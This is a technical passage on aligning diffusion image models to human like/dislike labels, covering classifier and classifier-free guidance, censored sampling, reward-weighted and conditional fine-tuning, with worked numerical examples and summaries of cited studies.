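In principle, r_t is easy to learn by training a classifier on noised images to predict their original labels. With either of the usual losses, the classifier's best prediction is the average probability of a "like" given x_t, which is exactly r_t. Chen and colleagues point out that such classifiers are hard to train on very noisy data, which sometimes limits classifier guidance.

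Most developers already have a reward model trained on clean images and would rather use it, but like any ordinary image classifier, it is unreliable on noisy images. Suppose the reward model in the example is a logistic curve, σ(1.386 x), which correctly gives 0.8 at +1 and 0.2 at −1. Applied to the noisy value, it gives an extra term of 0.693 instead of the correct 0.5625.

The more common shortcut is to apply the reward model to x̂_0, the network's best estimate of the clean image. *Diffusion Generative Inverse Design* (2023) replaces the exact average in this way. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) notes that the shortcut avoids learning a separate function for each noise level but makes the sampling approximate. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.650, which is 16% too large.

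The shortcut takes the like probability of the average image, whereas the exact formula averages the like probabilities. At x_t = 0 the average image is 0, which the base model never produces and nobody has rated, so the reward model's output there depends on how it interpolates between rated images. A straight line, 0.5 + 0.3x, fits the two like probabilities just as well as the logistic curve, and with it the shortcut gives exactly 0.5625. Two reward models can therefore give the same output for every image the base model produces and still guide the sampler differently.

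For real images, the problem is greatest at high noise, where x̂_0, the average of the possible clean images, is blurry. A blurry hand may get a low rating even though most of the sharp hands that were averaged to produce it are fine. At low noise, the possible clean images are nearly identical, so their average is close to all of them and the error is small.

### What disliked images add

The base distribution is a mixture of the liked and disliked ones, because every image receives one label or the other:

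p(x_0 | c) = r̄(c) p⁺(x_0 | c) + [1 − r̄(c)] p⁻(x_0 | c)

Adding noise preserves the mixture. Differentiating the noised version and dividing by p_t gives a relation between the scores:

s = r_t s⁺ + (1 − r_t) s⁻

At any noisy image, the base score lies on the straight line between the liked and disliked scores, and r_t sets its position. Zheng and colleagues prove the same result for velocities. The three scores lie on one line even for a real image, where each score is a vector with many thousands of entries. In the example, every score is a single number, so any three would lie on a line.

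The base score is halfway between the other two at x_t = 0, where r_t is 0.5. At x_t = 1, r_t is 0.72 and the scores are −0.694 for liked images, −0.874 for the base model and −1.338 for disliked images. The base score is closer to the liked score here because a noisy image at this point usually comes from an image that people like.

Rearranging the relation shows how disliked images help:

s⁺ = s + [(1 − r_t)/r_t] (s − s⁻)

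Moving from the base score away from the disliked score gives the liked score, if the step has the right length. This is useful only when data is limited, because unlimited liked images would determine s⁺ on their own. If people like 90% of the images near some x_t, the liked score differs from the base score by only a tenth of the gap between s⁺ and s⁻, while the disliked score differs by nine-tenths. The larger difference is easier to measure, so the few dislikes give the clearest signal. When most images are bad, the few likes do. Zheng and colleagues use this relation to train one network on both kinds of image, and found that training on liked images alone made their model collapse.

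Disliked images also reduce the zero-point problem. Suppose a stricter rater lowers the log-odds of a like by 2 for both images in the example, so the like probabilities fall to 0.35 and 0.03. A more lenient rater raises them by 2, to 0.97 and 0.65. The quality difference between the images is the same for both raters, but the liked score changes a lot.

| Rater | Like probabilities | Liked score | Disliked score | Gap |
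|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.35 and 0.03 | 0.778 | −0.185 | 0.963 |
| Original | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.563 | −0.563 | 1.125 |
| Lenient | 0.97 and 0.65 | 0.185 | −0.778 | 0.963 |

A lenient rater likes most images, so keeping only the liked ones hardly changes the model. The difference between the liked and disliked scores depends much less on how lenient the rater is. It equals the gradient of log[r_t/(1 − r_t)], the log-odds of a like. At zero noise, the rater's strictness and the prompt's difficulty cancel out of this gradient completely, but at higher noise levels they cancel only in part, as the table shows.

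In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) use this gap for guidance. They fine-tune one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then add the difference between their predictions, times a weight, to the base prediction. Reproducing the liked score exactly would require a weight of 1 − r_t, which varies from one noisy image to the next, but they use a constant that the user chooses. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives the liked score at x_t = 0, and a weight of 1 gives twice that score.

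The straight-line relation also requires the labelled images to come from the base model. If another model made them, the base model is no longer a mixture of the two fine-tuned copies, and there may be no weight that recovers s⁺. The difference between the copies still points from rejected images towards preferred ones.

### Comparison with the KL-penalised optimum

Conditioning on a like weights each clean image by r, whereas the KL-penalised optimum weights it by exp(r/τ). The derivation above works for any positive weight, so the score of the optimum has the same form:

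s*(x_t, t, c) = s(x_t, t, c) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0, c)/τ) | x_t, c]

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved this formula for a general reward in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Conditioning on a like is the special case where the reward is log r and τ is 1.

If the reward is r itself, the optimal model in the example favours +1 over −1 by a factor of exp(0.6/τ). The liked distribution favours it by a factor of 4, so the two distributions match when τ = 0.6/log 4 = 0.433. They can match only because there are two images. With three equally common images and like probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the liked distribution has the ratio 9:5:1. The KL-penalised optimum always has the same ratio between the first and second images as between the second and third, so no value of τ reproduces 9:5:1.

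The two targets also differ in how far they can move the model. Conditioning on a like can make an image at most 1/r̄ times as common as before, which is a factor of 2 if people like half of the model's images. The target that uses τ has no such limit when τ is small. Developers who want a stronger effect must therefore raise the guidance weight, lower τ or condition the improved model on a like again.

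The extra term is also harder to learn for the KL-penalised optimum than for conditioning. Conditioning uses the average of r, which an ordinary classifier learns when trained on noisy images. The KL-penalised optimum uses the average of exp(r/τ), and averaging r before taking the exponential gives a different result. In the example with τ = 0.433, the gradient of the average reward, divided by τ, is 0.650, while the exact term is 0.5625. With τ = 0.1, the two values are 2.81 and 0.93.

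Lu and colleagues show that both common approximations, regressing the reward on noisy data and applying the reward to the denoised estimate, are inexact at every noise level above zero. They instead train a network to compare several noisy samples, using exp(r/τ) on the clean versions as soft labels. The network's gradient would be exact with unlimited data and network capacity. In their two-dimensional tests, this method outperformed the approximations, particularly when the reward had a large weight, which is also where the example shows the largest error.

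### Why stronger guidance is not stronger reweighting

Jiang and colleagues describe classifier-free guidance as approximately sampling from a density in which the condition's probability has the power w. For likes, that density would be proportional to p(x_0 | c) r(x_0, c)^w. The mismatch that Lai and colleagues identified for guidance in general then takes the following form. The exact score of the density is the base score plus

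∇ log E[r(x_0, c)^w | x_t, c]

whereas guidance adds

w ∇ log E[r(x_0, c) | x_t, c]

With w = 2 in the example, guidance gives a score of 1.125 at x_t = 0, but the exact score for a density reweighted by r² is 0.827.

The last column of the next table converts each score into the clean value that it implies, x̂_0 = (x_t + 0.64 s)/0.6.

| Target or method | Score at x_t = 0 | Implied clean value |
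|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 |
| Liked distribution | 0.563 | 0.60 |
| Reweighted by r² | 0.827 | 0.88 |
| Only +1 | 0.938 | 1.00 |
| Guidance with w = 2 | 1.125 | 1.20 |

Guidance with w = 2 overshoots even the distribution that contains only +1. It points to a clean value of 1.2, which is outside the range of the data, so no reweighting of the two images could have this score. A pixel pushed past its natural range would look too bright or too saturated.

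An error in the score does not always cause an equally large error in the final samples. In this example, solving the deterministic sampler's equation numerically with w = 2 at every noise level gives +1 about 94.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% in the target with r². The two figures are close because the sampler can end at only two places, and the overshoot disappears once a sample is near one of them. Real images vary continuously, so the overshoot can carry a sample somewhere else.

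*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not sample from its supposed target distribution. Translated into likes, one of its examples has two groups of images that do not overlap, and people like every image in one group and none in the other. Then r is either 1 or 0, and raising it to any power w above zero leaves it unchanged, so the target is the same for all such w. Yet as w grows, the guided samples gather at the edge of the liked group that is farthest from the disliked one.

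For two groups on a line, the probability that a sample lands close to the outer edge provably approaches 1 exponentially fast as the guidance weight w grows, even with perfect scores. Guidance therefore favours images that are unlike the disliked ones, which need not be the images people like best. If raters reject dull colours, for instance, strong guidance could make the colours as vivid as possible even though raters are equally happy with moderate ones.

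Strong guidance does more harm when the scores are imperfect. In the same setting, the sampler first moves beyond the edge of the data and then returns. It passes through regions with little training data, where a small score error can prevent the return. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases where a large enough w sends nearly all samples outside the data, however small the score error averaged over the data. They suggest choosing the largest weight at which the sampler does not leave the data and return.

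In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) also concluded that guidance does not sample from the density that motivated it. They found that guidance has different effects in the random sampler and in DDIM, so the guidance weight alone does not determine the distribution of the outputs. For the random sampler, they showed that in the limit of very small steps, guidance is equivalent to alternating between denoising towards the conditional distribution and sharpening the result at the current noise level. This helps to explain why guidance still works well in practice.

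In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the exact guided distribution for a special case. They model the conditional distribution as a mixture of normal distributions whose centres are equally far from a common midpoint, and the unconditional distribution as a single normal distribution at that midpoint. Guidance with weight w then multiplies the distance of each centre from the midpoint by w, which exaggerates the distinctive features of each type of image. It also concentrates the samples around the image that the sampler produces when it starts from zero instead of random noise, which reduces variety. The researchers found both effects in large pretrained image models and showed that the concentration has a limit.

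Their model fits guidance with a prompt better than guidance with a "like" label. They assume that the unconditional model is a coarse approximation because models without a prompt produce much poorer images. In preference training, the base model is already conditioned on the prompt, and its distribution includes all the liked images as well as the disliked ones. This is closer to the example of Chidambaram and colleagues, where the base distribution is a mixture of two groups.

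Selecting among several samples can approximate the density reweighted by r^w, which guidance misses. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, describe soft best-of-N sampling, which generates N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to a power of the classifier's output. The result approaches the reweighted density as N grows. In the example with w = 2, this method gives +1 in 72% of draws with two candidates and 87% with four, compared with the target of 94.1%. Each extra candidate requires another full run of the sampler.

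### What guidance does improve

Although guidance does not sample the expected distribution, it does raise the expected reward. The same three authors prove this in Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*. For any positive reward r, they add w(s⁺ − s) to the base score, where s⁺ is the score of the base distribution reweighted by r. Starting from the same noise, the guided sampler has a higher expected reward than the base sampler for every w above zero. The gain is an integral, over all noise levels, of

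w · r_t(x_t) ‖s⁺(x_t, t) − s(x_t, t)‖²

up to a positive factor that depends on the noise level. Every part of this is positive unless the two scores agree. If r is the like probability, guidance therefore increases the share of images that people like, even at weights where it no longer matches any simple reweighting.

The theorem applies to the random sampler with exact scores and very small steps, although the paper also bounds the errors from larger steps and imperfect scores. The theorem doesn't limit how far the guided model moves from the base model. If r comes from a reward model, the guarantee covers only the reward model's predictions, so it would still hold if the guided sampler exploited the reward model's mistakes.

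A second result compares guidance at weights above 1 with the liked distribution instead of the base model. For likes, the extra guidance lowers the expected value of 1/r. This average depends mostly on the least-liked images, even when they are rare, because an image that half of people like contributes 2 while one that only 1% like contributes 100. Raising the weight is therefore guaranteed to lower the average, but not to make typical images better liked.

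Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, found a more direct link to the KL-penalised objective. He studied the training of a one-step generator, a network that turns noise into an image in a single pass, to imitate a guided diffusion model. He showed that this training is equivalent to maximising a reward with a KL penalty summed over noise levels. The reward is the log ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional one, also summed over noise levels, and the guidance weight is

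w = 1 + 1/τ

A guidance weight of 2 thus corresponds to τ = 1, and a weight of 7.5 to τ of about 0.15. If the liked distribution replaces the conditional one, the log ratio at each noise level is log r_t plus a constant. The implied reward then depends on how well people would like the images that could lie under each noisy version, not only on the finished image. Luo describes guidance as "secretly doing RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but his proof covers the training of one-step generators and does not show that an ordinary guided sampler reaches the KL-penalised optimum.

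## Steering an unchanged model with a classifier trained on labels

To sample from the liked distribution, a developer needs the diffusion model and an estimate of how likely people are to like each noisy image. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) showed that a few dozen labels can be enough when the goal is narrow. They took models that already made some good images and suppressed one fault in each, such as a watermark, without changing the models' weights. They call this censoring. A "like" here means only that the image lacks the fault.

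### The procedure

The diffusion model generates a batch of images. A person views them in a grid and clicks on the bad ones, and the rest count as good. The researchers train a small classifier r_φ on these labels. During sampling, they add the weighted gradient w ∇ log r_φ to the diffusion model's score at every step, with w between 1 and 5 depending on the task.

The classifier's cross-entropy loss gives good images a weight α below 1. Most tasks use α = 0.1, so good images count a tenth as much as bad ones and the classifier learns to reject doubtful images.

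This also makes the guidance stronger than expected from w. In the watermark task, the model made almost eight good images for every bad one, but each classifier trained on equal numbers. Together with α = 0.1, this multiplies the predicted odds of a good image by about 0.013. For two images with true like probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the classifier would predict 0.56 and 0.013. The liked distribution raises the first image's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 2, but this classifier raises it by a factor of 44, even at w = 1. That is fine for removing watermarks, because losing a few church images the classifier is unsure about does no harm. For a general preference, it would narrow the outputs much more than the labels justify.

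### Noised or clean training images

Yoon and colleagues trained some classifiers on noised copies of the labelled images and others on the clean images. They applied the clean-image classifiers to the denoised estimate x̂_0, accepting some error because x̂_0 is an average of possible images.

A classifier for clean images is easier to train with so few labels because the researchers could start from ResNet18, a standard network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and retrain it on their own labels. Pretrained classifiers for noised images are much less common. On the hardest task, finding "broken" pictures of bedrooms, a noised-image classifier trained from scratch fitted its training data but recognised only 71% of new bad images and 43% of new good ones. When this classifier guided the model, 15.7% of the generated images were bad, compared with 12.6% without guidance.

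However, the clean version needs more computation because at every step the gradient has to pass back through the large diffusion network that produces x̂_0.

### When bad images are rare

If one image in nine is bad, a person has to label about 90 images to find ten bad ones. The spare good images are useful, but adding them all to one training set makes it unbalanced. Yoon and colleagues instead trained five classifiers. Each received all the bad images and an equally large random draw of the good ones. They then multiplied the five outputs:

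r_φ = r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_5

One low output makes the product low. Five outputs of 0.9 give 0.59, but four of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.07. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the guidance term adds up five gradients. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave single classifiers five times the guidance weight.

The last four columns of the table give the percentage of bad images.

| Fault | Bad examples | Labelling time | No guidance | One classifier | Five classifiers | Five, with repeated steps |
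|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Watermarks on churches | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4 | 3.02 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| Broken bedrooms | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6 | 8.68 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Unwanted text in "A photo of a human" | 100 | Up to 5 minutes | 23.7 | 7.10 | 3.86 | 1.24 |

The last task used Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the others used models trained on a single kind of image. Five classifiers roughly halved the remaining faults in every task. A single classifier trained on all the good images did slightly better than the balanced one on sevens and bedrooms but worse on the other two tasks.

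The final column adds recurrence, in which the sampler puts the noise back after each denoising step and repeats the step, for a total of four passes. For sevens and bedrooms, it also makes five small changes directly to x̂_0 to raise the classifier's output. On the two hardest tasks, these additions removed about two-thirds of the remaining faults, so the headline results depend on extra computation as well as on the labels.

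The bad examples can also come from outside the model. Yoon and colleagues also trained on 30 screenshots of watermarked stock photographs, which cut watermarks to 1.4%. This helps when a fault is serious but too rare to find by sampling.

### When bad images are common

An ImageNet model had the opposite problem when generating pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. Many of the training photographs show anglers holding up their catch, and 68.6% of the generated images contained a human face. Bad examples were easy to find, but too many faces remained after one round of labelling.

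The researchers therefore labelled in rounds. They trained a classifier on ten good and ten bad images, used it to guide the sampler, labelled ten more of each from the guided outputs, and retrained the classifier on all the labelled images. The share of images with faces fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. Recurrence and the direct adjustment of x̂_0 reduced it to 1.0%. All the labelling took no more than three minutes.

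The rounds helped because of which images people labelled, not just how many. Training once on 30 good and 30 bad images from the unguided model left faces in 6.8% of generated images, three times as many as when the same number of labels was spread over three rounds. Faces that remain after a round of guidance are ones the classifier missed, so labelling them corrects its mistakes. Repeated rounds are impractical for rare faults, because once only 1% of images are bad, people have to label about 1,000 to find ten more bad ones.

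### How the results were measured

People judged the final images, rather than another classifier. For each setting they labelled five runs of 500 images, or 1,000 for tench, so the 0.76% reported for watermarks is 19 bad images in 2,500. Evaluation therefore took thousands of labels, far more than training. The researchers did the labelling themselves, which matters little for watermarks but more for bedrooms, where they had to write down seven criteria for "broken".

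Diversity was judged only by eye, from large sets of unselected samples. Precision, the share of good images, doesn't measure it, since a sampler that drew the same clean church every time would get a perfect score. Because strong guidance tends to reduce variety, the lack of a diversity measurement is a gap in the evaluation.

They also compared guidance with rejection sampling, which generates images normally and discards those with a low classifier output. On tench, using the classifier from the first round, rejection left about 30% bad images even with a strict threshold, compared with 17.8% for guidance. On bedrooms, a strict threshold left 2.3% bad images, compared with 4.56% for guidance alone and 1.36% for guidance with recurrence, which runs every step four times. Rejection kept 56% of the bedroom images at that threshold, so each accepted image took about 1.8 runs of the sampler.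 For this task, rejection therefore gave most of the benefit with less computation than guidance with recurrence.

### Training the classifier on pairs

Yoon and colleagues gave each classifier one well-defined fault to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PC-Diffusion*, tried to capture general preferences by training a classifier S on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, again leaving the diffusion model (Stable Diffusion v1.5) unchanged. If A is the preferred image and B the other, the loss is

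L = −E log σ(τT log[S(A_{t−1})/S(A_t)] − τT log[S(B_{t−1})/S(B_t)])

where T is the number of noise levels. The classifier learns to raise its output more over one denoising step for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Wang and colleagues derive this loss from DPO, a common method for fine-tuning on pairs, but theirs needs no reference model.

At each step, the sampler adds ∇ log S(x_t), scaled by γ and by the variance of that step's fresh noise. If the classifier's output falls from one step to the next, the sampler adds noise and tries again, up to five times.

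The theory supports this sampler only loosely. The derivation corresponds to γ = 1, but the experiments use γ = 25,000. A classifier whose output barely varies might need such a large factor, but then its output is not the probability that an image is preferred. The sampler also requires the output to rise at every step, which conditioning on a like does not, because the estimated probability of a like can fall during sampling that ends in an image people like.

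The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which automatic scorers gave PC-Diffusion's image the higher score. The first number in each cell is for PartiPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, and the second is for the HPS benchmark's prompts. DPO, SPO and KTO are versions of the same model fine-tuned on preferences.

| Compared with | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
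| Unguided model | 62, 75 | 83, 83 | 71, 66 | 59, 58 |
| DPO | 57, 51 | 71, 69 | 65, 55 | 43, 54 |
| SPO | 50, 43 | 63, 55 | 45, 36 | 61, 72 |
| KTO | 57, 52 | 43, 41 | 52, 52 | 45, 52 |

PC-Diffusion clearly beats the unguided model and mostly beats DPO, but its results against SPO and KTO are mixed. The reported win rates are not based on human judgments, and PickScore was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, so its scores are not independent evidence.

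### Retraining the classifier on guided samples

Guidance changes the noisy images that the classifier has to rate. A classifier trained on noised outputs of the base model may be accurate on those and unreliable on the guided ones, and the mismatch grows with the strength of the guidance. Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, correct this with repeated rounds of their own. In each round they

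1. run the guided sampler from pure noise down to a randomly chosen noise level, and keep the noisy image x_t;
2. finish the image with the base model alone, without guidance;
3. score the finished image, and add x_t and its score to the training data;
4. retrain the classifier on the data from all rounds.

The second step matters because the exact guidance term averages over the images that the base model would make from x_t. Yoon and colleagues instead added noise to finished guided images. Guided images are good more often than the base model's images are, so a classifier trained on them will tend to overrate x_t.

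The new classifier also predicts more than an average. It divides the range of rewards into bins r_i and estimates the probability R(r_i | x_t, t) of each. The guidance term is then

∇ log Σ_i R(r_i | x_t, t) exp(r_i/τ)

This is the exact term for the KL-penalised optimum if the predicted probabilities are right and the bins are fine enough. Users can change τ when they sample without retraining. Oertell and colleagues prove that the output distribution approaches the optimum as the rounds continue. Their proof assumes, among other things, that a classifier with accurate outputs also has accurate gradients.

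On Stable Diffusion v1.5, guidance raised the median aesthetic score from 5.62 to 6.31, compared with 6.11 from choosing the best of several unguided images. In a second test, which rewarded small file sizes, guidance shrank the subject, moved it to the edge of the frame or simplified the scene.

Both rewards came from automatic scorers, which can rate any number of images. The aesthetic classifier used about 20,000 images over eight rounds, so the method has not been shown to work from a few minutes of human labelling. A developer with only human labels would probably have to train a reward model first and use it to score the images.

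### Computation and other limits

The extra computation per image depends mostly on the classifier's input. Oertell and colleagues' classifier is 5 to 11 megabytes and works directly on the compressed noisy image, so no gradient passes through the diffusion network. Generating an image with it took 6.06 seconds, compared with 5.99 for the base model. Yoon and colleagues' best sampler for bedroom images repeats each of 1,000 steps four times and also passes gradients back through the diffusion network.

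A classifier can also reuse the diffusion network's own features. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) attached a small add-on to frozen models and trained it to reproduce the rankings of existing reward models. Given pairs of very noisy images, it picked the one people preferred 68% of the time, compared with 75% for HPSv3 on clean images. Guidance with the add-on raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's average HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70 and slightly raised a separate measure of image quality. The team turned guidance off at low noise, where it adds little and can distort fine details.

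Guidance can raise the classifier's output without improving the result. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) tested guidance on text that had to follow a strict format. The average classifier output rose from 0.4 to 0.6, but the share of valid texts hardly changed. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) attributes visible artefacts in images to the same adversarial effect.

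One way to limit the damage is to guide only where necessary. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier of noisy images to suppress nudity, applying guidance only at steps where the classifier detected a problem and mainly in the affected part of the picture. On one set of adversarial prompts, a vision-language model rated 84% of the results acceptable, compared with 65% when guidance acted everywhere at every step. But NudeNet, a standard nudity detector, flagged 70% of the images, about as many as without any guidance. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet wrongly flags swimwear and sportswear, but their own measure counts partial nudity as a success. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how nudity is measured.

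A classifier cannot add to what the base model is able to generate. Yoon and colleagues state that censoring is not meant to improve the good images, and they assume that the model can already generate some. If every picture it made of a tench included a human face, people would have no good examples to label, and the classifier could not guide the sampler toward pictures without faces.

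## Fine-tuning on labelled images by weighting or conditioning

Classifier guidance adds computation to every image the model generates. Fine-tuning uses the labels once, to update the network's parameters, and the ordinary denoising loss is enough. A developer can train only on the images people liked, weight each image's loss by its reward, or keep all the images and give the network each image's label as an input. These options differ in how much the disliked images contribute to training.

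### Training on the liked images

Suppose people label a batch of the model's own images, and the developer continues training on the liked ones with the loss

L = E_liked ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The loss is lowest when the network predicts the average of the noise that could have turned a liked image into x_t. This average converts to the liked score s⁺. With enough data, the fine-tuned network therefore samples from the liked distribution, without a classifier or any change to the sampler.

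The network can overfit the liked images if there are few of them, and repeating the fine-tuning on each new batch of the model's outputs can make the model collapse. If other systems made the liked images, as in much of Pick-a-Pic, the network learns to imitate those systems' winning images. Jiang and colleagues note that the images in their preference datasets are generally better than those of Stable Diffusion v1.5, so imitation helps that model. Imitation may not improve a newer model much.

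### Weighting by reward

Each image can instead count in proportion to its like probability, as estimated by a reward model:

L = E r_φ(x_0, c) ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The best prediction is now the weighted average E[r ε | x_t] / E[r | x_t], which again gives the liked score. In the example where an image is either +1 or −1, the noise in x_t = 0 is −0.75 if the clean value is +1 and 0.75 if it is −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is −0.45. Dividing by −0.8 gives 0.5625, the liked score found earlier.

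Weighting therefore has the same target as training on liked images, but it can also use unlabelled images. But any errors in the reward model become errors in the target. Weights of exp(r/τ) would give the KL-penalised optimum instead. At τ = 0.1, however, an image with a like probability of 0.9 would count about 1,100 times as much as one with a probability of 0.2, so a few images would dominate training.

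Weighting by r also favours easy prompts, because of the zero-point problem. In Lee and colleagues' data, an average colour image would get twice the weight of an average counting image. This imbalance matters because all prompts share the same parameters in a real network, whereas an ideal network would learn each prompt separately. Dividing each image's weight by the average reward for its prompt would remove the imbalance.

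Disliked images contribute little to this loss. An image with r = 0.1 still weakly trains the network to generate similar images, and no term in the loss trains the network to avoid them.

### Results with a pretraining term

Lee and colleagues used their reward function, trained on good and bad labels, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the loss

L(θ) = E_model[−r_φ(x_0, c) log p_θ(x_0 | c)] + λ E_pre[−log p_θ(x_0 | c)]

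In a diffusion model, the denoising error stands in for −log p_θ. The first average covers about 23,000 labelled images and 16,000 unlabelled ones, all generated by the original model. The second covers 625,000 web images from LAION-5B, which the team filtered with an automatic aesthetic scorer. (They write β for λ, but it is not the strength of a KL penalty.) The second term counteracts overfitting to the narrow set of generated images. It pulls the model towards attractive web images, whereas a KL penalty would pull it towards the reference model's own outputs.

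For each of 120 prompts, nine raters compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the original. Half of the prompts named objects that were not in the labelled data. In half of all comparisons, at least seven raters judged that the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. On image quality, at least seven raters preferred the original model in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 10%.

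The fine-tuned model sometimes produced oversaturated images, repeated an object or generated less varied images for the same prompt. The labellers had mainly judged whether images matched their prompts, and Lee and colleagues suspect that oversaturated images had received high ratings in the training set.

The next table shows how much the extra data helped. FID compares the generated images with photographs from MS-COCO, a standard captioned dataset, and lower scores are better. The reward comes from the same function that weighted the training images, so it is not an independent test.

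| Training data | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Both, with the pretraining term | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the unlabelled images reduced this increase, and the pretraining term then removed 60% of the remaining increase without lowering the reward.

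Using the reward function only to select images, a simpler method, worked almost as well as fine-tuning. The team generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest rewards. In a direct comparison, the fine-tuned model's images clearly matched the prompt better in 20% of cases, and the selected images did in 10%. The selected images had clearly better image quality in 20% of cases, and the fine-tuned model's images did in only 3%. Selection takes four times as much computation for each image kept, but it avoided most of the harm to image quality from fine-tuning.

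### Telling the network the label

Conditional fine-tuning keeps every image at full weight and gives the network the label y as an extra input:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c, y)‖²

The label can be text added to the prompt, such as "good image" or "bad image", or a special input token with its own learned representation. Text requires no new parameters, but the model already has associations with the words, whereas a new token starts with none. If the label is left blank in some training examples, one network learns the liked score s⁺, the disliked score s⁻ and the base score s. To generate an image, the user supplies the good label.

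Asking for the good label without extra guidance gives the liked distribution once more. The disliked images help only indirectly at this point, by training the parts of the network that all labels share. They matter more once guidance exaggerates the label. The sampler can extrapolate from the blank label to the good one, using s⁺ − s, or from the bad label, using s⁺ − s⁻. Because the base score is a mixture of the other two,

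s⁺ − s = (1 − r_t)(s⁺ − s⁻)

Guidance from the blank label therefore weakens where people like most of the possible images, but guidance from the bad label does not.

*Human Preference Score* (2023) wrote the label into the prompt, but only for bad images. A classifier trained on human choices compared images generated for the same prompt and picked out the preferred and non-preferred ones. The researchers put "Weird image." in front of the captions of the non-preferred images. They added real images and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the mixture with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Comparing images within a prompt prevents most of the bad labels from going to hard prompts.

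During sampling, "Weird image." serves as a negative prompt, which means that it takes the place of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance:

s_w = s(x_t, t, "Weird image.") + w [s(x_t, t, c) − s(x_t, t, "Weird image.")]

The bracket is the sum of two differences, one from the blank prompt to c and one from "Weird image." to the blank prompt. A single weight therefore controls both how closely the image follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids looking weird. The negative prompt also doesn't name the subject, so at high noise, before the subject is visible, it can represent only what is wrong with bad images in general.

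### Going beyond the liked images

Why should a guided model do better than the best-labelled part of its training data? Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, studied this question in reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses an action in each state to earn reward over time. For image generation, the state would be a prompt and the action an image. The advantage A(s, a) of an action is the expected future reward after taking it, minus the average for that state. Guidance on a "good action" label aims at the policy

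π_w(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) f(A(s, a))^w

where π̂ is the policy that produced the data and f gives the relative chance that an action gets the good label. A weight of 0 imitates all the data and a weight of 1 imitates the good actions. Higher weights favour the actions most likely to be good more strongly than the labelled data do. In the example with two images, +1 makes up 80% of the liked data but 94% of the target with w = 2.

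Their theorem states that reweighting the data policy by f(A) gives an expected return at least as high as before. The function f must be bounded, measurable, never negative and never decreasing as the advantage rises. These conditions also hold for f^w, so the theorem covers any weight of zero or more. For a single image with like probability r, the core of the proof is

E[r f(r)] / E[f(r)] ≥ E[r]

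This holds because better images receive at least as much weight as worse ones. With f(r) = r, the left side is r̄ + Var(r)/r̄, which is the average probability of a like under the distribution of liked images. A standard result then extends the argument from one decision to a sequence of decisions.

The theorem compares the new policy only with the original one, so it does not guarantee that raising w always helps. For single images, applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the exact target never gets worse as w grows. However, the theorem assumes that the sampler reaches this target exactly, which a guided sampler doesn't do. It also assumes that the advantages are correct. With human labels, the corresponding condition is that better images for a prompt are never less likely to get a "like". If raters reward vivid colours, the theorem guarantees that they will like the new images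 at least as often, but the colours may become more vivid to achieve this.

Frans and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using one network that received the label as an input token, with a blank in its place in 10% of the examples. In the first set of tests, a learned value function labelled an action as good if its estimated advantage was zero or more. Guidance had a higher average success rate than reward-weighted training of a diffusion policy on 14 of 17 tasks, tied on one and did worse on two. Some of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. In weighted training, some examples in each batch also had much more influence than others, whereas the conditional loss treats them equally. Developers can adjust w after training, but they must set the strength of reward weighting beforehand.

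With these labels, every action counts as definitely good or bad, so in theory the ideal policy is the same at every w above zero. Yet changing w still improved performance. Some of the benefit must therefore come from how guidance departs from its supposed target, an effect that Chidambaram and colleagues analysed.

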